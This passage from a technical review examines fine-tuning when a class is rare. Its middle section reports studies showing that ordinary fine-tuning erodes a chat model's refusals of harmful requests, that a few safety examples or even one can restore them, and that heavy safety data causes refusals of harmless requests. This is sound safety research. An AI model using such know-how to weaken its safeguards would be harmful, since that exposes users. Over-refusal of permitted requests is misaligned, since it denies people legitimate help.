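With all the labels, the larger model had an F1 of 0.67 on spam in both runs. With 400 labels, it scored 0 in one run and 1.00 in the other. Only one of the 18 fine-tuning runs across both models identified any offers, and its F1 on that class was 0.40.

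These scores are based on only two spam messages and one offer in the test set. An F1 of 0.67 means that the model either found one spam message with no false alarms or found both with two false alarms. The 0.40 means that it found the one offer and wrongly labelled three other emails as offers. Lucca's results show that performance was unstable with seven or eight examples. He suggests having at least 15 per class before trying again, but he chose that figure in advance and did not test whether it would be enough.

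*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) found similar trouble with a somewhat larger minority class. Only 11.8% of its English test texts were inoffensive. With 200 training examples or fewer, training repeatedly ended in degenerate solutions, in which separate runs made identical predictions. The models reliably avoided this only at 500 examples. If the training samples had the same balance as the test texts, they contained about 24 inoffensive examples at 200 and 59 at 500. Here too, models that had already trained on related data did better at small sizes.

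Collecting the rare class first does not always help. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) trained a Slovenian language model to judge whether a news article was negative, neutral or positive about a named person or organisation. Only 1.2% of the test records were negative. They added about 44,000 labelled training records in stages, either in random order or by cycling through the classes to favour the rare ones.

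Favouring the rare classes raised macro-F1 over random order by 6.3 points when the model had 1% of the pool and by 7.5 points at 5%. But random order was ahead by 5.2 points at 2%, and again from 10% to 40%. If negative records were as rare in the pool as in the test, a random 10% contained about 53 of them, while the order favouring rare classes had already used nearly all of the 530 or so available, so the model with about ten times as many negative records had the lower macro-F1.

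Macro-F1 covers all three classes, so this doesn't show that the model handled negative articles worse. The extra negative records replaced neutral and positive ones, and the model may have lost accuracy on those classes. Chance also played a part, since models trained on the same full pool differed by up to 3.3 points.

### Testing the rules of thumb

The table puts the curves side by side. Figures for single classes marked "about" are estimates from a class's average or overall share.

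| Study | Model | Task | What varied | Where performance rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marquardt and Brule | Llama 3.2 1B | Conversational tone | 100 to 9,000 examples | By 100 |
| Friedman and colleagues | BabyBERTa, from scratch | First digit is 1 | Examples and passes | 200 to 400 |
| Friedman and colleagues | BabyBERTa, from scratch | Word order | Examples and passes | 2,000 with ten passes, over 4,000 with four |
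| Allen-Zhu and Li | GPT-2 type, from scratch | Facts about invented people | Exposures per fact | Half of capacity at 100, full capacity at 1,000 |
| *Overcoming the Generalization Limits* | BART-base | Extracting aliases | Articles with an alias | Between 156 and 1,001 |
| *OpenAI Privacy Filter* | XLM-RoBERTa | 17 labels for personal data | 100 to 5,000 examples in total | Between about 6 and 30 per label |
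| *PolyRoute* | Multilingual text model | Sorting requests in a new language | 0 to 967 examples in that language | 93.8% accuracy with none |
| *SeaAlert* | RoBERTa | Severity of distress messages | Fraction of the training set | Levelled off at about half |
| Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues | Llama 3B | Manner of collision | 200 to 2,000 reports in total | Near 500 in total |
| Lucca | 0.8B and 4B models | Spam and offers | Up to 8 and 7 examples | Unstable throughout |
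| *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost* | Text classifier | Offensive language | Size of the training set | 500 in total, about 59 in the smaller class |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | SloBERTa | Sentiment in news | Size of the set and order of collection | No clear threshold for the rare class |

A target of 1,000 examples per class is neither necessary nor sufficient. The 17 personal-data labels needed far fewer, while BabyBERTa learned nothing about word order from 1,000 sentences, even after ten passes. The vulnerability detectors described earlier failed with about 17,500 patched functions. The alias study is compatible with the target but doesn't establish it.

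Reaching the target can also be expensive. Chatterjee and colleagues calculate that finding 1,000 examples of a class that makes up 1% of records would cost about €20,800 if a person paid €25 an hour checks each record in half a minute. The pharmacy's class makes up only 0.3% of its notes, so on the same assumptions it would have to check about 333,000 notes at a cost of about €69,000. Once someone had identified the class, the pharmacy could avoid most of this cost by having a program search for clearances below 30.

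The phrase "a few per thousand" is even less informative, because the number of examples depends on the size of the dataset. A share of 0.3% is 30 examples in a dataset of 10,000, 300 in one of 100,000 and 3,000 in one of a million. Thirty is fewer than the number of aliases that was too few for BART-base, but about the average number of examples per label that worked well for personal data. Three thousand is more than most of the curves in the table required.

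The pharmacy would learn more from plotting its own curve, adding 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 kidney patients to the same ordinary pairs. If double doses fell steadily, the pharmacy could better estimate how many more patients to collect. A flat curve would be harder to interpret, because the model might need more patients or might never learn the rule from examples of this kind. BabyBERTa, for example, showed no sign of the word-order rule at 1,000 sentences but had begun to learn it at 2,000.

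## What happens to safety behaviour that is rare in the fine-tuning data?

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. The data for later fine-tuning often contain few or no such requests. For instance, none of the pharmacy's 10,000 pairs has a refusal as its answer. If someone asks the fine-tuned assistant how to secretly give a relative a fatal dose, it should still refuse, but fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can make a refusal less likely.

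A few safety examples can repair much of the damage, and in one study a single example was enough. But those models had already learned to refuse, so the result is weak evidence of how many examples it takes to teach a new rule.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Every answer in the pharmacy's data begins by doing what the prompt asks, usually with the word "Take". Training therefore makes the model more likely to start an answer this way. No example counteracts this, and the training loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests.

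Refusals may be especially easy to lose because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of the answer, according to earlier research cited in *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A model that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, so a modest change in the probability of those first words can change the whole answer. A model that stops refusing may still have the knowledge to recognise a harmful request, even though researchers often call the loss of earlier training "catastrophic forgetting".

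Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They measured harmful compliance, the percentage of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, which most papers call the attack success rate. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B had the weakest refusals, complying with 65.5% of the requests in one test, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 8B. Mistral became substantially less safe even when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was low.

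On most tasks, a learning rate ten times as high did much more damage to the safety behaviour of all three models, but it also tended to improve their task accuracy. A developer who chooses the learning rate by task accuracy alone could therefore weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

### Adding safety examples to the mixture

The simplest remedy is to mix harmful requests, paired with safe answers, into the fine-tuning data. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that Llama models became much safer when such examples made up a few per cent of the data, but that too many made them refuse harmless requests.

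In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of 2,483 safety examples to test which kinds work best. The collection includes refusals of harmful requests, safe responses to harmful requests that don't refuse, and refusals of harmless requests. In preliminary tests with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests improved safety the most.

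The researchers then added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture. They either chose the safety examples at random or used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests designed to get around a model's refusals. Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

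| Safety examples added | Share of the data | Random selection | Balanced refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.2% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The first 50 examples helped only a little, and most of the improvement came between 50 and 250. Balanced selection helped most at 100 and 150 examples, where it lowered harmful compliance by about 7 percentage points more than random selection did. Interpolating between the random results suggests that 150 balanced refusals did about as well as 200 random examples would have. By 1,000 examples, the advantage had almost disappeared.

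According to the abstract, 0.05% additional data reduced harmfulness by 41%, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5%. The number of ordinary examples stayed at 20,000, so the experiment also can't show whether the number of safety examples or their share of the data made the difference.

### Choosing examples by what the model lacks

A model may learn little from a refusal if it would have refused that request anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving three models harmful requests and separating those each model refused from those it answered. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned the models on one group or the other. In all three models, harmful compliance was lower after training on the requests the model had answered than after training on those it had refused.

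Their selection method, DataRx, turns this into a score. It compares the model's internal representation of a request and its answer with two reference points at each layer of the network. One is the average representation of 100 refusals, and the other is the average for 100 harmful answers. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the strength of the refusal is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l,r_l)-\cos(h_l,c_l)\right]$$

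Here $L$ is the number of layers, $h_l$ is the representation of the request and answer at layer $l$, $r_l$ is the refusal average and $c_l$ is the harmful average. The cosine is higher when two representations point in more similar directions. An example's score is $R(x,y_{\text{safe}})-R(x,y_{\text{own}})$, where $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the answer in the safety dataset and $y_{\text{own}}$ is the model's current answer. The score is high when the dataset contains a refusal for a request that the model would answer.

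The researchers added one safety example for every 100 task examples, about 70 to 100 in total, from either BeaverTails or Aegis, both public datasets. They also tried Pham and colleagues' balanced refusals. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests.

| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
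| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, highest scores | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, highest scores | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety examples, probably because some of the dataset's answers don't refuse. One answer, for example, complies with a request for ways to slip an insect into someone's food. A hundred examples can apparently do a lot of harm if enough of them are like this, so a developer who adds safety data needs to check the content of the answers as well as the number of examples.

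Roughly two-thirds of the improvement over random BeaverTails examples came from switching to balanced refusals, and the rest came from the DataRx score. With Aegis, the score outperformed balanced refusals by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

A separate comparison gives better evidence that it helps to look for what the model lacks. The researchers ranked examples either by the full score or only by the strength of the refusal in the dataset's answer. Ranking by the full score led to lower average harmful compliance in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B with Aegis, the average was 0.67% with the full score and 3.36% with refusal strength alone.

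The exact size of the benefit is less certain, because another table in *DataRx* gives 17.2% and 5.5% for Llama 3 8B with the highest-scoring examples, instead of 13.7% and 4.3%. The methods that appear in both tables rank in the same order.

### Recovery from a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models after fine-tuning instead of adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data. They first damaged the refusals of several chat models by fine-tuning them either on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers or on ordinary tasks. They then trained each damaged model on a single refusal.

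They chose the refusal from 256 candidates covering 11 categories of harm. A good candidate had to bring the model's answers to harmful requests back towards those of the original model, while leaving its answers on the task unchanged. For one example, the selection rule amounts to choosing the candidate $i$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,\pi_i)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

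Here $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model, $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model, and $\pi_i$ is the fine-tuned model after further training on candidate $i$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over requests.

The chosen example paired the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short refusal and a reminder to follow security guidelines. The models trained on it for ten epochs, or passes. Each pair of numbers in the table shows harmful compliance after fine-tuning, then after training on the refusal.

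| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful answers | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Database queries | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| Mathematics | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

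The repair reduced performance by no more than 0.3 points on any of the three ordinary tasks. It also worked after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. With GPT-4.1, the researchers had to use ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. Harmful compliance fell from 12.4% to 0.0%.

Some single examples repaired the damage better than others. In a test on Llama 2 7B, training on the request about security checks reduced harmful compliance from 95.2% to 0.0%. Training on a refusal to write malware, the least effective example, still reduced it to 16.4%.

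Zhang, He and colleagues explain this by the structure of the gradient, the change to the model's weights that an example calls for. A weight matrix in a model of this size has thousands of rows and columns, so a gradient could in principle point in thousands of independent directions. The researchers split the gradient for a refusal into such directions, each with a size $\sigma_i$, and calculated how much of the total lay in the largest $k$:

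$$\mathrm{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

For Llama 3 8B, the largest 20 directions accounted for 92%. A matrix with so few important directions is approximately "low-rank". Changing the weights along only about 20 of these directions was enough to restore the refusals.

Some of this concentration is expected, because the gradient from one short text can't have more independent directions in a weight matrix than the text has tokens. It is more informative that the main directions for the request about security checks overlapped strongly with those for the average of all 256 candidate refusals (0.88 for Llama 3 8B, where 1 is complete overlap). They were also nearly opposite to the directions from harmful training examples. Training on one refusal therefore changes the model in much the same direction as training on hundreds would.

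### Restoring a rule and teaching one

A request about security checks contains no information about hate speech or fraud. If training on that single example makes a model refuse harmful requests about those topics too, the model must already have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The example makes it act on that distinction again.

The models' final scores support this interpretation. Mistral 7B ended between 16.4% and 18.5% in the table, and Qwen2.5 7B between 9.1% and 10.3%, both a little below their own starting levels. If the example had taught a general rule of refusing harmful requests, Mistral would probably have ended much closer to Llama's 0.0%. The selection method is also designed to bring each model back to its earlier behaviour, because it uses the original model's answers as its target.

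The scores fell slightly below their starting points, which could mean that the models had become more inclined to refuse in general. The study's main tests can't rule this out, because they include harmless tasks such as mathematics and database queries but no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Pham and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much earlier training matters. They compared Llama 3, which has had no training as a chat assistant, with Llama 3 Instruct, which has, and scored harmfulness from 0 to 4. Going from 50 to 100 random safety examples lowered the score by 14% for Llama 3 (from 2.09 to 1.80) and by 35% for Llama 3 Instruct (from 1.28 to 0.83). The same examples did more for the model that had already learned to refuse, but this is only suggestive because Pham and colleagues don't give either model's score without safety examples.

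A shared, low-rank gradient isn't enough to teach a model something new. The low-rank structure explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not how the model learns when the change should apply. Suppose the pharmacy trains its model ten times on one kidney patient whose correct dose is 5 ml. Examples of other kidney patients might well push the weights in a similar direction, towards half the usual dose. But unless the model already connects low clearance with a smaller dose, training will push it towards half doses for healthy patients too.

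The pharmacy may still be partly restoring a lost behaviour. The original model may have learned in pretraining to halve the dose for kidney patients, before fine-tuning taught it to copy the usual dose. The pharmacy could check by giving the original model these patients' notes. If it gets the doses right, a few well-chosen examples might bring the behaviour back. Otherwise, the one-example result gives no reason to expect a quick repair.

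### When models refuse harmless requests

Safety examples can also make a model refuse too much. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "smash" an exam next week. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct replied that it couldn't help. The reply had the correct form for a refusal, but the request was harmless. The model may have refused because "smash" often appears in violent requests.

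Liu and colleagues attribute such false refusals to repetitive wording in safety data. They compared the answers in three large safety datasets with answers to general instructions, using about 100,000 from each source.

| Measure | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | Tülu 3, safety part | General instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | 9.18 | 11.11 | 10.05 | 12.05 |
| Variety within 50-token segments | 0.672 | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.753 |
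| Distinct two-token sequences | 4.8% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Distinct three-token sequences | 40.8% | 54.1% | 31.2% | 71.6% |

Token entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of all tokens. It is higher when a text uses many different tokens about equally often. If the logarithm is to base 2, as the size of the values suggests, 9.18 corresponds to about 580 equally common tokens and 12.05 to about 4,240. Variety within segments is the average fraction of distinct tokens in a 50-token stretch. The last two rows give the number of distinct sequences as a percentage of all sequences of that length.

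The safety answers are less varied on every measure, though by very different amounts. Across the three safety datasets, entropy averages about 10.1 and the two-token figure about 10.1%. The study's introduction gives these averages as about 9.2 and 4.8%, but those are the values for WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three datasets on both measures.

The wording of repetitive refusals is easy to learn, because once an answer has begun "I'm sorry, but", the model can predict most of the rest without using the request. Only the first word or two depend on whether the request is harmful. The model could get those words right with a shortcut, such as refusing any request that contains a violent word, unless the fine-tuning data also include harmless requests with such words.

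Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data. They measured false refusals on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The reported false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% with 10% safety data, 84% with 40% and 97% with only safety data.

The increase was not completely steady, and the starting point is odd because a model fine-tuned without safety data would not normally refuse most harmless requests. The paper also describes the measure as the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts, which is not the same as the percentage of them the model rejects. More importantly, the experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the wording of the refusals, so it supports the claim that more safety data leads to more false refusals, but not the claim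 that repetition causes them. A better test would keep the requests the same and vary only the wording of the refusals.

The proposed remedy doesn't settle the question either. Liu and colleagues found that larger shares of safety data distorted the model's internal representations, a distortion they describe as variation collapsing into a few directions. After they added a term to the training loss to counter this, the model's XSTest score rose from 0.51 to 0.86 (higher is better). But the term is the negative of a ratio like CER, so minimising it concentrates the variation further. One passage of the paper describes the term as penalising concentration, while another describes it as encouraging concentration. The remedy may work, but its success isn't evidence that the collapse explains false refusals.

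Other studies also found that the amount of safety training matters. Pham and colleagues found that false refusals rose as they added safety examples, while safety gains levelled off. In *DataRx*, safer models generally refused more harmless requests. Zhang, He and colleagues also saw more refusals of harmless requests when they moved a model's weights too far in the direction that restores refusals.

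Refusal can also depend on the grammatical form of a request. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that 16 models were better at refusing harmful requests phrased as commands than the same requests in other forms.

Selecting examples for safety alone could make false refusals more common. The highest-scoring examples in *DataRx* tended to have short answers, and short refusals are likely to repeat the same few phrases. A developer who picks the examples that most reduce harmful compliance may therefore end up with the least varied refusals. They would not notice any increase in false refusals without also testing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

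## Do oversampling and loss weighting repair the fault?

The pharmacy could give its 30 kidney patients more influence without finding new ones, by training on their notes more often or weighting errors on them more heavily in the loss. This can work if the notes contain enough information to distinguish the correct rule from the alternatives and the model has not yet used that information. Neither method can work if a shortcut fits every note as well as the correct rule does.

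Language models have improved when researchers gave critical words more weight or balanced a small training set. However, none of these experiments tested a single rare rule in isolation, and in some classifiers heavy weighting eventually worsened results on the rarest cases.

### Repeating or reweighting the 30 patients

Oversampling shows the model examples of a rare class more often than they occur in the data. To balance 30 kidney patients against 9,970 ordinary ones, the pharmacy would have to repeat each kidney patient about 332 times in every pass. After three passes, the model would have trained on each of them about 1,000 times.

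Loss weighting leaves the data alone and multiplies the loss on each example by a weight. A common choice is the inverse of the class's frequency:

$$w_c=\frac{N}{C\,n_c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $C$ the number of classes and $n_c$ the number of examples in class $c$. A kidney patient gets a weight of 10,000/(2 × 30), or about 167, and an ordinary patient gets about 0.5. The ratio is again 332.

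On average, oversampling and loss weighting push the model in the same direction, but oversampling does so more steadily. With weighting, about 91% of batches of 32 still contain no kidney patient, and in a batch that contains one, that patient supplies over 90% of the total weight. Weighting can also have a weaker effect if the training code divides each batch's loss by the total weight in that batch, because no kidney patient can then count for more than one whole batch. The 30 patients then supply about 8% of the loss weight over a pass through the data, instead of half.

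Balancing makes learning the rule reduce the model's loss by about 34 times as much. Without balancing, a model that ignores the clearance assigns a probability of 0.3% to half the usual dose, and its average loss on the dose is about 0.020 nats. With balanced weights, the best such a model can do is assign 50% to each dose, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats.

But a model that still hasn't learned the rule may now halve the dose for patients with healthy kidneys. A smaller factor, such as 10, is a compromise. Learning the rule then removes about 6.5 times as much loss as it does without weights, and a model that doesn't use the clearance gives the half dose a probability of only 2.9%.

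### Focal loss

Focal loss, which comes from object detection in images, doesn't require anyone to identify the rare class. It reduces the loss on whatever the model already predicts well:

$$\text{FL}(p)=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct token and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. At $\gamma=0$ this is the ordinary loss, and $\gamma=2$ is a common setting.

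Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to every token except the dose in the pharmacy's 40-token answers. It ignores the clearance when predicting the dose, so it gives the kidney patients' correct dose a probability of 0.003. With the ordinary loss function, the 30 halved doses account for about 4% of the total loss. With $\gamma=2$, they account for over 99%, because the factor $(1-p)^2$ shrinks the loss on each well-predicted token ten-thousandfold or more.

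Focal loss can't distinguish a rare rule from a mistake, though. If 1% of the ordinary answers contained a wrong dose, those 100 errors would outnumber the 30 kidney patients and get most of the emphasis. Focal loss also doesn't balance the two groups, so a model that never learned to use the clearance would end up giving the half dose a probability of about 10% and would still write the usual dose.

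### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects for class frequencies in the model's scores. In its simplest form, it leaves training unchanged and picks the class with the highest adjusted score:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\,\left(z_y-\log\pi_y\right)$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit for class $y$ and $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training data. Another version adds $\log\pi_y$ to the logits during training and leaves it out afterwards. In the pharmacy, the adjustment raises the logit for the half dose relative to that for the usual dose by $\log(0.997/0.003)$, or about 5.8.

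Logit adjustment helps only if the model already gives the half dose a higher probability for patients who need it. Suppose the model gives the half dose a probability of 4% for the patient with a clearance of 22 and 0.1% for a healthy patient. The shift raises these to about 93% and 25%, so both patients get the right dose. If the model gives the half dose 0.3% for everyone, the shift raises it to 50% for everyone, which doesn't help identify the patients who need it.

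### From labels to written answers

These methods are easiest to use with a classifier trained on labelled classes. The pharmacy has neither, which affects each method differently.

| Method | Does someone have to identify the class? | Use with generated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversampling | Yes | Works without changes, because it alters only the data |
| Weighting examples | Yes | Works, but most of the extra weight goes to the form |
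| Weighting tokens | Someone has to mark the important tokens | Works if the training code accepts a weight for each token |
| Focal loss | No | Works, but also emphasises errors and unusual wording |
| Logit adjustment | Yes | Rarely practical, because a class has no logit of its own |

Oversampling is often the only option for a developer who uses a company's fine-tuning service. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* recommends changing the data in such cases because developers often can't change how a proprietary model trains.

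Weighting a kidney patient's whole answer by 332 multiplies the loss on every token, including words like "by mouth". In a 40-token answer, only one fortieth of the extra weight goes to the token for the halved dose. Weighting only the dose token avoids this, but someone has to find that token in every answer.

Logit adjustment has a more basic problem. The token "5" is half the usual dose of one syrup and the full dose of another, so raising its logit everywhere would cause new errors. A program could work out the half dose for each prescription and raise only that number's logit, but if it could also read the clearance, it could apply the rule itself.

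### More emphasis, same information

The regression we used earlier to compare share and number can also show when weighting helps. A prediction of 1 again means half the dose. Besides the template and clearance features, it now has one for the phrase "Renal patient", which no ordinary note contains. The penalty is 100 on the clearance feature but only 10 on the phrase, because a fixed phrase is probably easier to learn than the meaning of a number. The last two columns give the prediction for a kidney patient with and without the phrase in the note.

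| Training notes without the phrase | Weight on kidney patients | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0 of 30 | 332 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 30 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 30 | 332 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

If all 30 notes contain the phrase, the weights make the model fit its training data almost perfectly, but it still gives the usual dose to a new patient whose note lacks the phrase. If three notes lack it, the same weights raise the prediction for such a patient from 0.09 to 0.91, because those three notes are evidence against the shortcut and the weights increase their effect on training.

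The regression is optimistic in one respect, because it has no way to memorise three individual notes. A language model does.

### The case against importance weights

Even when weighting helps, its effect may not last. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the training data. Early in training, the heavier class dominated the predictions. By the end, most weighted networks applied the label "dog" to about the same fraction of test images as the unweighted networks did.

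On average, 82% of the differently weighted models chose the same label for a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because Byrd and Lipton combined nine runs into a majority vote for each weighting before comparing them. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning.

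The explanation is easiest to see in a choice between two answers. Let $m$ be the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Once $m$ is large, the loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of 332 changes it to

$$332\,e^{-m}\approx e^{-(m-5.8)}$$

The weight is therefore equivalent to requiring an extra margin of 5.8, the same number as in logit adjustment. If a model can fit every training example, it can keep lowering its loss by increasing all the margins, so a fixed difference of 5.8 matters less and less. Byrd and Lipton built on a proof that, when a line can separate two classes, long training moves a linear model's boundary towards the one with the widest margin. The position of that widest-margin boundary depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

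Anything that keeps the margins small should preserve some of the effect of loss weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights inside the network, and batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, both did this, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They considered regularisation an unsatisfactory remedy because a developer would have to adjust an unrelated penalty to get the intended weighting.

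Later work mostly accepts the observation but narrows its consequences. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained it formally using the solutions that gradient descent favours and the margins it produces. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a result showing that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect a model's performance on new data, through the margins and through the balance between the training data and the cases of interest.

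*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, again found that the effect of weighting faded with training. On an unbalanced set of photographs, a weighted loss made no visible difference to the network's predictions.

The pharmacy's training is much shorter than 1,000 passes. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a margin of about 4.6 over its alternatives, so an extra 5.8 would still matter. But if the model would learn the shortcut anyway with longer training, weights only make it learn the shortcut sooner.

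### When heavy weighting backfires

Repeating a few examples hundreds of times can also do harm. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on datasets that include CelebA (celebrity photographs) and CivilComments (online comments). It measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. A group combines a class with another feature, such as hair colour with gender.

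On both datasets, oversampling and loss weighting caused worst-group accuracy to fall sharply as training went on, which the paper calls "catastrophic collapse". The researchers think the models overfitted to the smallest group within the smaller class, because balancing the classes repeats those few examples most often or gives them the most weight. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

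The three pharmacy notes without "Renal patient" would be such a group. They are the most valuable notes in the data, and balancing by oversampling would show the model each one about 1,000 times. The model might well memorise these three patients before it learned anything general about clearance.

Balancing the groups instead of the classes did not solve the problem. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found the same sharp drop on CelebA and CivilComments when oversampling or weighting equalised the groups. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, weighting the groups also lowered worst-group accuracy. The paper attributes this to overweighting noisy examples.

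Both papers compared these methods with subsetting, which deletes examples until the classes or groups are the same size. Subsetting avoids repetition but loses information. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, subsetting by group worked well, but subsetting by class removed too many examples from groups that were already small. For the pharmacy, subsetting would leave 30 kidney patients and 30 ordinary ones, too few to show when the dose should stay the same.

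Oversampling can still help with some problems. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, heavier oversampling moved the output weights of rare classes further apart, which counteracts the minority collapse described earlier. The paper reports test accuracy for the best of four oversampling rates, so a developer who had to choose the rate in advance might get lower accuracy. Minority collapse is also a poor match for the pharmacy's error.

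### Weighting the critical words in air traffic instructions

The clearest gain in a language model comes from the air traffic study by Chang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,035 utterances with the ordinary loss and with a version that weights each answer token:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\sum_t\alpha_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t\alpha_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss on token $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is its weight. Altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways got the highest weights, waypoints and taxiways got intermediate ones, and speeds and radio frequencies got lower ones.

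| Measure | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| AR-Geo | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| All actions correct | 0.464 | 0.638 |
| Strict recovery | 0.396 | 0.584 |
| Heading recall | 20.8% | 67.7% |

The gap in strict recovery is 94 of the 500 test utterances, too many to blame on the choice of test cases. But the model trained with the weighted loss also made three passes through the data, while the one trained with the ordinary loss made two, so some of the gain may come from the extra pass. Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B with the weighted loss. Both improved greatly, but neither was fine-tuned with the ordinary loss for comparison.

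The jump in heading recall may also have come more from Qwen3-8B learning to split phrases as the annotators did than from it learning the rule. The heading errors described earlier were often only differences in where to split the phrase, and the weighted loss may mainly have corrected those.

More importantly, the weights depend on how critical an item is, not how rare. If the pharmacy gave the dose token in each 40-token answer a weight of 10, the dose would account for about 20% of the loss weight instead of 2.5%. That would help the model learn doses alongside the wording. But 99.7% of the doses would still be the usual ones, so the loss would favour the usual dose by the same ratio as before. To counter that as well, the pharmacy would have to weight the kidney patients' doses more heavily than the others.

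For the readback task, Chang and colleagues weighted both tokens and whole examples. They gave tokens in the risk level a weight of 2.0 and those in the explanation 0.5, and they weighted examples with several critical errors nearly three times as heavily as correct readbacks. They did not report a run with the ordinary loss on this task, so the effect of weighting whole examples is unknown.

### Balanced or natural proportions

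In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a safety filter for Taiwanese users by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Their main training set had 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, roughly the rate they expected in real use. They compared it with a balanced set of 2,336 prompts.

The two sets have the same number of unsafe prompts, about 1,168, but these make up a different share of each set. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe. We calculated the counts in the last two columns from the published rates.

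| Training set | Precision | Recall | Unsafe prompts missed (of 133) | Safe prompts flagged (of 532) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.18% unsafe | 0.992 | 0.940 | 8 | 1 |
| 50% unsafe | 0.962 | 0.962 | 5 | 5 |

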